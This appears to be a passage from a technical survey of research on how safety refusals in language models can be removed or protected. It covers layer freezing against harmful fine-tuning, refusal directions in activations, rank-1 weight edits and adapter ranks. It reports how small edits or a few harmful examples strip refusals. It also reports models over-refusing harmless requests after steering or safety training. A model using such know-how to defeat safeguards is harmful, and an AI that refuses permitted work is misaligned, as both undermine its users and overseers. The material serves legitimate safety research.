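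The rates in this experiment are oddly high for benign data. Qi and colleagues recorded only 5.2% on AdvBench after a full pass over Alpaca, also by phrase matching, so the training settings must have differed considerably. The differences between rows are more informative than the absolute rates. The experiment also didn't train on harmful examples, which would probably have been harder to resist.

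Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism, which would explain the result. They borrow the idea from work on toxic text in GPT-2, which found that safety training had taught the model to bypass the regions that produce toxicity without removing them. If only a few weights carry safety, fine-tuning should be able to bypass them easily. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not trace any such route inside the fine-tuned model. Still, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites similar failures, where freezing the parameters that researchers had linked to safety did not keep the model aligned.

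Other researchers had more success with whole layers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, identified a short run of consecutive middle layers that are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. In Llama 2-Chat 7B these are layers 6 to 14. They proposed fine-tuning every layer except those, and found that this largely preserved refusals. But they fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and backdoor data, so they did not test what happens when someone deliberately trains the model to comply with malicious requests.

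### Freezing layers against harmful data

Lee and colleagues ran that missing test in October 2026 on six models from four separately pretrained families: Llama 3.1 8B and a variant called Tulu 3, two sizes of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B. They attacked each model with rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices, trained on 5 to 100 harmful examples, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

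They first looked for where the damage lay in the attacked models. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and, at one chosen layer, replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's. This made no difference in the early layers, but past a certain depth refusals returned abruptly, even though all the later layers still had their fine-tuned weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 100 examples, this happened at about layer 15 to 17 of 32, and in the other models between 47% and 81% of the way through the layers. The decisive damage therefore seemed to lie at or before that depth.

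Lee and colleagues then froze every layer up to roughly that depth and repeated the attack with 100 examples. As a control, they froze the same number of final layers instead. The ranges below cover the three seeds. The refusal rate comes from phrase matching with a fluency check, and the share of unsafe answers comes from the classifier Llama Guard 3.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before attack | Refusals after attack, early layers frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, early layers frozen | Unsafe answers, control |
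|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

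Freezing the early layers showed no benefit when responses were scored by matching refusal phrases, but the classifier found fewer unsafe answers in every model, and far fewer in OLMo 2 13B. Lee and colleagues traced the disagreement to harmless answers that contained no refusal phrase, which made up 30% of responses when the early layers were frozen and 7% when nothing was. These answers were fluent, and two thirds included a legal or ethical warning. A refusal rate alone would therefore understate how much freezing helped, although most answers were still unsafe in most of the models.

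Full fine-tuning gave the same main result as LoRA. When Lee and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with the same layers frozen, it refused 0 to 1% of requests. It gave unsafe answers 67 to 85% of the time, compared with 89 to 92% under LoRA, but the two runs used different optimisers and learning rates. In the full fine-tuning control, which left only the first 14 layers trainable, the model fitted the harmful data much worse but still lost all its refusals, so a model apparently can stop refusing without learning the harmful data well.

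They also tested freezing the layers that Li and colleagues had published for four models, again with full fine-tuning and harmful data. Refusal rates fell from more than 92% to between 0 and 19%, and freezing an equally wide band of later layers worked about as well. This shows that the protection does not extend to deliberate attacks, but it doesn't contradict the original results, which came from different training data.

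### Where the damage goes

Freezing layers 0 to 17 of Llama 3.1 8B moved the damage to later layers. In the unrestricted attack, refusals returned when Lee and colleagues restored the original activations at layer 15, but with those layers frozen, they had to go as far as layer 27 or 28. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the depth unchanged, as one would expect if training mainly changes the middle layers when they aren't frozen. In the five other models, the damage also moved above the frozen layers, by two to nine layers.

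Fine-tuning compensated for the frozen layers by changing the others more. As Lee and colleagues froze more of Llama 3.1 8B, the total size of the update fell to 55% of its unrestricted value, while the average change to each matrix that was still trainable rose to 157%. This is the best available evidence that fine-tuning finds other ways to remove safety training when layers are frozen, because it measures how much the remaining layers changed. However, Lee and colleagues tested the full series of freezing boundaries on only one model, and all the attacks used one harmful dataset.

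Training very few layers can be enough to remove a model's refusals. Training only the first four layers reduced refusals to 0–32% on all six models, and 50–95% of the answers were unsafe. Training only the last four removed nearly all refusals from most of the models, but the answers were often less harmful. In Qwen2.5 14B, for example, at most 2% were unsafe.

With only the last layer trainable (about 0.4 million parameters in Llama), Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi still ended with refusal rates between 0 and 13%. Under this restriction, 45 to 62% of Llama's answers were unsafe, compared with 93 to 98% when every layer was trainable. For Qwen, only 0 to 3% were unsafe with the last layer trainable. Changing a late layer can apparently stop a model from producing the words of a refusal without making it comply. Earlier layers may matter more for compliance, since changes there can affect all the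 computation that follows.

### When freezing works

Freezing was much more effective against small amounts of harmful data. The table shows refusal rates for the smaller amounts that Lee and colleagues compared. These amounts differ between models because some models lose their refusals more easily than others.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Early layers frozen | Same number frozen elsewhere |
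|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

On Llama, the protection held at 10 examples but failed by 25. The Yi result is little evidence about location, because freezing either end of the model protected it. OLMo 2 13B is missing because the unrestricted attack failed at the doses tested.

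These results are for purely harmful data. A fine-tuning provider is more likely to receive a useful dataset with some harmful examples in it, so Lee and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples of which 5, 15 or 35% were harmful. With 5% harmful, the model refused 74 to 92% of the time when the early layers were frozen, compared with 0 to 10% when no layers were frozen, and it learned the intended task almost as well. With the early layers still frozen, the refusal rate fell to between 8 and 14% with 15% harmful examples, and to between 0 and 4% with 35%.

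The amount of harmful data seems to matter more than the length of training. A run on five harmful examples makes only about 6 weight updates, while one on 100 examples makes 75, so freezing might only have delayed the loss of refusals. But the mixed runs all made 75 updates, and freezing still preserved refusals when only five of the examples were harmful.

A provider that freezes these layers could therefore protect customers whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples. Freezing them would not stop someone who can add more harmful examples, and it is irrelevant to open-weight models, whose users control the training.

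### Whether inspection predicts where training acts

In these experiments on Llama and OLMo 2 7B, small amounts of harmful data did much less damage when the layers identified by inspection were frozen than when the same number of other layers were. With 100 examples, the choice of frozen layers no longer affected the refusal rate. One explanation that fits both results is that refusals are easiest to remove by changing the layers that inspection identifies, so training changes those first and needs more data to get the same effect through other layers. The larger changes to the remaining layers are consistent with this, but nobody has directly measured how hard it is to remove refusals through each set of layers.

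Lee and colleagues cite a precedent from knowledge editing, a 2023 study of how models store facts. It found that when a tracing method located a fact in a layer, editing that layer was not the best way to change the fact. Inspection identifies the parts a model uses now, but training can change any part that helps lower the loss, including parts that played little role before.

Inspection methods also give different maps because they measure different things. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) scaled the weights of one layer at a time up and down by 10 or 20% and counted refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, scaling up some layers increased refusals, scaling up others reduced them, and most layers had little effect. But they counted refusals of harmless requests that contain alarming words, so their map may describe the model's tendency to refuse too much. Uniform scaling also differs greatly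 from the changes fine-tuning makes. Two methods disagreed even within the study by Lee and colleagues. In two models, restoring activations brought refusals back at a depth below the last layer that writes the refusal direction, and in two others the depth was above that layer.

Studies that add safety tend to favour the middle or later layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman put rank-1 adapters on 16 of the 48 layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and compared early, middle and late bands of equal size. The middle band gave the best balance of safety and reasoning, but the bands overlapped, and this result does not show which band is easiest to use for removing refusals. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) built adapters for Gemma 2 2B from safety-related features in chosen layers. Adapting layer 20 gave 96.2% safe answers, and adapting layer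 5 gave 95.4%, even though safe and unsafe behaviour looked almost identical at layer 5. Adapting all 26 layers gave 92.4%.

Developers can also use training to change where a model stores safety. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) freezes the weights it identifies as safety-critical, gradually deletes the most important of them, and continues safety training so that other parts of the model take over their role. It reports that attacks that delete a small set of weights no longer work afterward. The small regions that Wei and colleagues found may therefore reflect how developers trained Llama 2-Chat more than any limit on where a model can store safety.

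The choice of which layers to train mattered most in the two OLMo 2 models. With only the last layer trainable, OLMo 2 7B still refused 66 to 73% of the time, and OLMo 2 13B refused at least 90% of the time and gave no unsafe answers. Both models were less well protected when only the first layer was trainable. They lost their refusals when Lee and colleagues trained the first four layers, so the protection depended on freezing nearly all the layers. It is unclear why late layers influence refusals so much less in these models than in Llama or Qwen. A freezing defence developed on OLMo 2 alone would have looked far stronger than it is.

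## How many directions refusal occupies in a model's activations

As a transformer processes text, it keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every attention block and MLP reads this vector and adds its output to it. In Llama 3 8B the vector has 4,096 dimensions, and certain directions in that space appear to correspond to concepts such as sentiment or truth. If refusal depended on just one such direction, a very small change to the weights could remove it.

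### Suppressing and adding one direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction of this kind in all 13 chat models they tested. In each model, the direction is a difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Qwen (four sizes), Llama 2 (three), and Yi, Gemma and Llama 3 (two each). Their developers had used different kinds of safety training, so the result does not depend on one training method.

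The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the component of every activation along the refusal direction, at every layer and token, made them refuse far fewer. In Llama 3 8B, the share of responses containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. The share that Llama Guard 2 judged safe fell from 97% to 15%, so some responses contained no refusal phrase but were still judged safe.

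In a test with 100 harmless instructions, adding the direction to the models' activations at a single layer made them start refusing these too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Each test covers a weakness in the other. Suppressing the direction might stop refusals by damaging something they need, such as the ability to understand the request. Adding the direction might force refusals even if ordinary refusals do not use it. A model with the direction removed could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked, so the intervention does not simply block certain phrases.

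Other abilities mostly survived. In 11 of the 13 models, scores on MMLU, a science exam and school mathematics changed no more than would be expected from chance. In Qwen 7B, one of the two exceptions, the mathematics score fell from 48% to 42%. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and a good answer often has to push back against the question, which is close to refusing.

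The result was also weaker for some models when they were given a system prompt. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without each developer's default system prompt. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model with the direction removed | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
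| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt has lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's is a single neutral sentence. The wording doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Llama 2 prompt had little effect on the two Qwen models that received it (75.5% and 78.0%). Llama 2 also seems to follow system prompts more closely in general. With the direction removed, the Llama 2 models could still refuse many requests if a prompt instructed them to be safe, so their refusals can't depend on that direction alone. However, an attacker with the weights can leave the prompt out.

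Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and warn that it may not hold for larger or proprietary models. They are also unsure what the direction represents, and suggest it could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. In four models, the base version, before any chat training, also had activations along this direction on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Safety training may therefore have linked refusal to a distinction the model had already learned.

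### Removing a direction is a rank-one change

The same edit can go into the weights permanently. Let r̂ be the direction, scaled to length 1 and written as a column of d numbers, and let W be a matrix with d rows and k columns that writes to the residual stream. The edited matrix is

W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

The term r̂ᵀW is a row of k numbers, so multiplying the column r̂ by it gives a matrix in which every column is a multiple of r̂. The change to W therefore has rank 1, and it has the same form as a LoRA update with B = −r̂ and A = r̂ᵀW. After the edit, W′ can write nothing along r̂. For example, if r̂ pointed along the first coordinate, the edit would set the first row of W to zero and leave the other rows unchanged.

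Arditi and colleagues made this change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and showed that it is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction from the activations. A rank-1 adapter on all of those matrices could therefore reproduce the edit and remove most refusals in these models, but training one would not necessarily find this solution.

The edit is far more constrained than such an adapter. In a model with a width of 4,096, it depends on one vector of 4,096 numbers, which all layers share, and the existing weights determine everything else. Rank-1 adapters on 64 square matrices have 524,288 trainable numbers, 128 times as many, because each adapter has its own B and A. The edit still alters every layer, so the vector's size does not measure how much the model changes.

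Arditi and colleagues also compared the edit with ordinary LoRA. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with a rank-16 adapter on 243 harmful requests and answers to them from a Mistral model that rarely refuses. The last two columns below give the loss on web text and on the original model's answers to harmless instructions. A higher loss means the model predicts that text less well.

| Llama 3 8B | Refusal phrase found | Judged safe | Loss on web text | Loss on original model's answers |
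|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95% | 97% | 2.348 | 0.195 |
| Direction removed | 1% | 15% | 2.362 | 0.213 |
| Rank-16 LoRA | 0% | 8% | 2.382 | 0.273 |

The adapter removed slightly more refusal than the edit, but on a test of about 100 requests a gap of seven safe answers could easily be chance. The adapter also moved the model further from its usual behaviour, raising the loss on the original model's own answers by 0.078, against 0.018 for the edit. Some of the adapter's increase probably comes from style, because fine-tuning on Mistral's answers teaches the model to write like Mistral as well as to comply.

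Even a rank-16 adapter on only the attention matrices has more than 3,000 times as many trainable parameters as the direction has components. The two methods had similar outcomes, which suggests that removing refusals did not require most of the adapter's capacity. But Arditi and colleagues did not check whether the adapter worked by suppressing the same direction.

### Many directions that each control refusal

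A model may have more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They optimised a vector, rather than averaging activations, so that adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them without changing answers to harmless requests. These vectors lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less than the averaged directions did. Part of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw on that test may therefore come from an imprecise direction rather than from the loss of refusals.

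They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone with N dimensions contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where every λ is zero or positive

and the vectors b are at right angles to each other. With two vectors the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is the inside corner of a box. Negative values are not allowed because they would push against refusal. The goal was a cone in which any direction, not just the vectors at its edges, would both cause refusals and remove them.

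To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone, and found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models. As the dimension rose, more of the sampled directions removed few refusals, and quality fell faster in smaller models. They suggest that a wider residual stream has room for more separate refusal directions (the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has a width of 5,120, against 1,536 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version).

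Directions at right angles can still interact because later layers combine them nonlinearly, so a five-dimensional cone does not prove that there are five separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction from Gemma 2 2B, a second direction at right angles to it also became weaker in the later layers. They therefore count two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer.

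Several directions passed, though each new one removed fewer refusals than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate. With four removed, the rate was higher than with the averaged direction removed, and it improved little after that. Removing several averaged directions from different layers brought no such gain. This is the study's best evidence for more than one mechanism, since removing more directions should not have helped if they were all versions of the same thing.

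Wollschläger and colleagues may have missed mechanisms that look quite different, because they optimised every direction towards the same example answers, which they produced using the averaged direction. Optimisation can also find directions that control a model's behaviour but that the model never uses. To check for this second problem, they searched for strings of text that weakened one of the independent directions when added to a harmful request. Those strings got past refusals 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction did, so text input alone can affect at least one of the independent directions.

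### What further safety training changes

Another way to count directions is to compare a model's activations before and after safety training. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already had safety training but still complied with many jailbreaks. Pan and colleagues trained it further to refuse them, which cut its average StrongREJECT score from 0.65 to 0.05. They then fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones and counted how many independent directions were needed to explain most of the change.

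The number of refusal directions depended on the layer and the training method. After supervised fine-tuning, one direction was enough in each of the first 10 layers. The number peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one at the final layer. After preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, the number kept rising through the final layer. Pan and colleagues think the paired data led to more varied outputs.

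One direction dominated in each layer, and in the later layers it predicted quite accurately whether the model would refuse. Removing the dominant direction of layer 25 eliminated the model's learned refusals. The minor directions had narrower roles, and some responded to features of jailbreaks, such as fictional framing or role-play, rather than to harmful content. Removing one minor direction in layer 14 stopped the model from refusing one kind of jailbreak without affecting its refusals of other kinds. Suppressing most of the minor directions while keeping the dominant one also reduced refusals.

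These results show what extra training against jailbreaks added to one model. The comparison starts from the released model, so it leaves out the effect of the developer's earlier training. Pan and colleagues expect the number of directions to grow with larger models and more varied data.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A model may use different directions to recognise that a request is harmful and to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's assessment of the request. A forum summary of the same work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, adds that a model can internally treat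 a request as harmless and still refuse it.

*HARC* (2026) measured the angle between the two directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that they diverge most in the late layers. It reports a similar structure in five model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in gpt-oss, which means they are close to perpendicular.

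The causal evidence is more limited. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tested for a causal effect by adding the harmfulness direction and counting how often a model reversed its stated judgment. Qwen2.5 14B reversed 33% of its judgments. Llama 3.1 8B reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that included a random direction for comparison. The trigger for refusal also varied among the four models. It seemed to be harm in two of them, though only one of those results was causal. A third model responded to moral content more broadly, and the trigger in the fourth was unclear.

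If the separation is real, fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals and leave its recognition of harm untouched. This would be consistent with how small an update is enough to remove refusals, since the model would only need to stop acting on that recognition. It would also mean that the averaged direction of Arditi and colleagues, which comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests, may mix recognition of harm with refusal.

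### Refusals for different reasons

Models refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is too vague or needs an ability they lack. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The directions for refusals concerned with safety and content policy were closer to one another than to the rest.

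Even so, adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. As the push grew stronger, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, at much the same rate for every direction. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, which might cite a policy or ask for missing information. The overlap between the directions may explain some of the similar effects. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, pushing the activations 10 units along one also moves them 5 units along the other.

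When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals fell sharply on most of the safety-related prompt sets, but the model still refused 30 to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types of refusal suppressed refusals much more broadly.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* by measuring how many directions are needed before adding another stops improving control. For refusals that come from safety training, one was enough in both Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Three extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. Removing one direction was also enough when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues found that this was not enough in Llama 2, a result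 that may be particular to that family.

But Wang and colleagues found that even five directions didn't fully control refusals when an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing three or more directions began to make the responses incoherent, so the test results are unclear beyond that point. Harmful fine-tuning mainly targets the refusals that safety training produces, and both studies support a simple form of control for those refusals.

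### Varied refusals and the dimension of refusal

Many refusals in safety datasets start with the same few words, which may be one reason refusal is so easy to remove. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

Training on a refusal's first token pushes the model's final activation towards the output vector for that token and away from a weighted average of the vectors for all the tokens the model might have written. If every refusal begins with "I", the push is nearly the same for every request, and the changes accumulate along one direction. Labunets measures this with stable rank, which describes how many directions account for most of a matrix's size. For the table of first tokens in a set of refusals, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common first token. It is 1 if all the refusals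 start with the same token, and 16 if 16 first tokens are equally common.

The stable rank of the activations is much lower than that upper figure, because the model's other computations reshape the signal. In the released OLMo model, Labunets measured how each harmful request moved the activations away from their average on harmless requests. Even with 60 requests, the stable rank of these movements was only about 1 to 3, so most requests moved the activations in much the same way.

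To test whether varied wording changes this, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. Because the questions were harmless, the model was learning new refusals. Labunets compared the models when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank, mainly in the middle and later layers, and removing a single direction eliminated fewer refusals. The largest drop in the refusal rate from removing a direction at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

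If those rates come from the same 40 questions, they correspond to 22 and 15 lost refusals, a difference of only seven. A separate test without any training showed the same trend. Labunets chose sets of 80 harmful requests that differed in how many ways the dataset's refusals began, and the sets with more varied openings had a higher stable rank. With those sets, removing one direction raised harmful answers less, but the effect on refusals was slight.

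The study covers one small model and one kind of attack. Labunets did not test removing several directions at once, and does not expect varied refusals to be a complete defence. Labunets also did not test harmful fine-tuning, which can change a model in more ways than removing one direction can. A model that still refuses after one direction is removed might stop refusing after harmful fine-tuning with a rank-1 adapter.

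Still, the results make it less likely that refusal is necessarily low-dimensional in language models. The number of directions seems to depend partly on the training data, and Pan and colleagues found that it also depends on the training method. A count from one model therefore may not apply to another with different safety training.

### One sufficient direction and several contributing ones

One direction can be enough to control refusal even if other directions also matter. Suppose a model refuses whenever three directions together contribute more than 10 points. The table shows three harmful requests that activate those directions to different degrees.

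| Contributions of the three directions | Total | First removed | Second removed | Second and third removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 3 | 12 (refuses) | 6 (complies) | 9 (complies) | 6 (complies) |
| 8, 4, 4 | 16 (refuses) | 8 (complies) | 12 (refuses) | 8 (complies) |
| 8, 6, 6 | 20 (refuses) | 12 (refuses) | 14 (refuses) | 8 (complies) |

In the top row, removing any one of the three directions is enough to stop the refusal, so each would look like the single refusal direction. Adding more than 10 points along any of them would also make the model refuse a harmless request. In the middle row, removing the first direction is still enough, but the smaller ones have to be removed together. Similarly, removing several independent directions from Gemma 2 2B worked better than removing one. In the bottom row, removing any single direction fails to stop the refusal. More varied refusals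 would ideally move a model towards that row by spreading the signal across directions, so that enough remains after one is removed.

In real models, removing a direction in an early layer changes what later layers compute, so the contributions do not simply add up. An averaged direction can also combine several features. If harmful requests always activated those features in the same proportions, the features would together move the activations along a single line, and removing that one direction would remove all of them. Pan and colleagues suspect that the refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues is such a combination.

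Successfully removing a direction therefore shows that the remaining signal was too weak to cause a refusal on the requests tested, but not how many features contributed. To show that refusal is one-dimensional in the stronger sense, researchers would have to remove the direction and then find that no others affected refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found several other directions that affected it.

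## The rank of the weight changes that add or remove safety

Removing a refusal direction by hand makes a rank-1 change to each weight matrix, but training may learn a very different change. The rank of the learned change depends on the data, the optimiser, any limit on the update and the number of directions involved in safety. Much of the evidence comes from studies that add refusals, because some of them train the same model on the same data with both full fine-tuning and adapters.

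### Adding refusals to reasoning models

Training a model to reason at length often weakens its refusals, and further safety training tends to make it worse at reasoning, a loss called the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether the safety tax depends on the form of the weight update. They used three models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, two based on Qwen (7 and 14 billion parameters) and one based on Llama (8 billion). They trained each on harmful requests paired with refusals, using either full fine-tuning for five passes over the data or rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices for ten passes.

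After every pass, they measured safety on 310 StrongREJECT requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They measured reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), GPQA and two sets of programming tasks.

Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but less accurate. The rank-1 adapters improved safety about as much and mostly kept accuracy close to its original level. Accuracy fell slightly for the 14-billion-parameter model on programming and for the Llama model on AIME, while the smallest model's accuracy sometimes rose. Results were similar on a second safety benchmark, BeaverTails.

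Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute the harm to reasoning to the high rank of the full update. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the update has a stable rank of 40 to 100 in most layers. This is at most 2% of the model's width, but far more than the single direction that seems to control refusal. They suggest that the extra directions add nothing to safety and disturb weights used for reasoning.

The experiment does not isolate rank as the cause, because using the same learning rate for both methods does not make their updates comparable. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from unnecessary refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned model often refused to write code unless the test forced it to begin. A model trained only on refusals can lower its loss by refusing everything.

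*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows this more clearly in ordinary instruction-tuned models. The researchers trained three models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts, using full fine-tuning on those prompts alone, full fine-tuning with 12,000 general examples added, and rank-8 adapters on those prompts alone. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that succeeded on the WildJailbreak test set and accuracy on MMLU.

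| Model and measure | Before | Full, safety data only | Full, general data added | LoRA, safety data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, jailbreaks | 40.1% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 70.4% | 67.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreaks | 18.3% | 0.1% | 15.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 54.5% | 9.3% | 63.4% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B, jailbreaks | 56.7% | 0.0% | 29.4% | 7.2% |
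| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 56.8% | 6.3% | 55.5% | 53.4% |

Guessing on MMLU gives about 25%, so Llama's score of 9.3% means it was mostly not answering. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. The adapters avoided most of this without any general data.

LoRA's advantage also depended on the training method. Mou and colleagues repeated the comparison with direct preference optimisation (DPO). When they trained Qwen on safety data alone, 29.4% of jailbreaks succeeded with LoRA, compared with 16.0% with full fine-tuning.

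### Which MLP matrices an adapter needs

Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied the adapter's rank on their 14-billion-parameter model and compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning that each version reached during training. Rank 1 did best on AIME and was at or near the top on GPQA. However, they kept α at 16, so the strength of the update changed along with its rank.

Adding adapters to the attention matrices did not help. Within the MLP, the up-projection expands each token's vector, the gate scales the expanded values, and the down-projection compresses them again. Adapters on the up-projection alone often matched adapters on all three matrices and did better on the programming tasks. Adapters on only the gate or only the down-projection did worse.

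The poor result for the down-projection is surprising, because that matrix writes directly to the residual stream, where the refusal direction lies. Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave the reason open. It may be that a rank-1 change to the up-projection can change the layer's output in many directions, depending on the input, because it alters thousands of intermediate values that the gate scales individually and the down-projection then combines. A rank-1 adapter on the down-projection can add only multiples of one fixed vector to that output. If this is right, even a single rank-1 adapter can change a model's behaviour in many ways.

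### Why spare rank can damage other abilities

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analysed a simplified case, in which a linear model that already does a base task perfectly learns a new one. The two tasks depend on separate sets of input directions, but the data for the new task contains a little noise in the directions that the base task uses. Since that noise is irrelevant to the new task, the best weights for those directions are zero. Full fine-tuning that runs to the end reaches those weights and destroys the model's ability to do the base task.

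A low-rank update cannot erase everything. If the new task needs r_new directions and the adapter has rank r, the adapter uses r_new of them to learn the task. It then uses the rest to delete the strongest directions of the base task. Under the assumptions of the analysis, the loss on the base task is at most about

C × (r − r_new) / (stable rank of the base task)

where C is the loss from forgetting the base task completely. Suppose the base task depends equally on 100 directions, and the adapter has three more than it needs. The model loses about 3% of C. If the base task depended on only four directions, the same adapter would cost it 75%.

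The theory therefore predicts that adapters will preserve complicated abilities such as reasoning better than simple ones. To check this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, a model without reasoning training, to refuse. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and performance on three language-understanding tests. They attribute this to instruction-following having a lower dimension than reasoning, but they measured neither dimension, and the model was also much smaller than the others. Mou and colleagues' results count against this explanation, because rank-8 adapters kept most of the general ability of three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

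### Why adapters fill the rank they have

Mou and colleagues trained refusal adapters for Llama 3.1 8B at ranks 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 and found that the number of non-negligible singular values in the weight changes equalled the adapter's rank. They conclude that the safety subspace has as many dimensions as the adapter's rank.

An adapter's rank caps the number of nonzero singular values in its weight change, so part of this result was guaranteed. The experiment adds only that none of the permitted values was close to zero. But the plots cover just the 12 largest values, so they do not show whether the last few shrink at ranks 16 and 20.

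The larger adapters used their extra directions, which they should have left almost unused if safety had a fixed dimension of, say, 4. But this doesn't show that safety needed 20 directions. Ordinary training doesn't penalize the use of spare capacity, so a larger adapter can also fit the particular wording, length and tone of the refusals in its dataset. The rank that an adapter uses therefore mainly reflects the rank the researcher allowed. Rank had only a slight effect on the results, though very high ranks weakened the safety gains somewhat and very low ranks reduced general ability more.

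A better measure is how much of the weight change is needed for safety. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama 2 7B with DPO on 65,600 preference examples and subtracted the old weights from the new ones. They kept only the strongest directions of the change to each matrix, added them back to the base model, and counted successful attacks on 100 AdvBench requests. Six directions per matrix were enough to bring the attack success rate within one percentage point of the fully trained model's.

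That number is compatible with a high stable rank, because the other directions may not affect refusals. It is still six directions in every matrix. A count based on jailbreaks might be higher, since plain AdvBench requests are an easy test.

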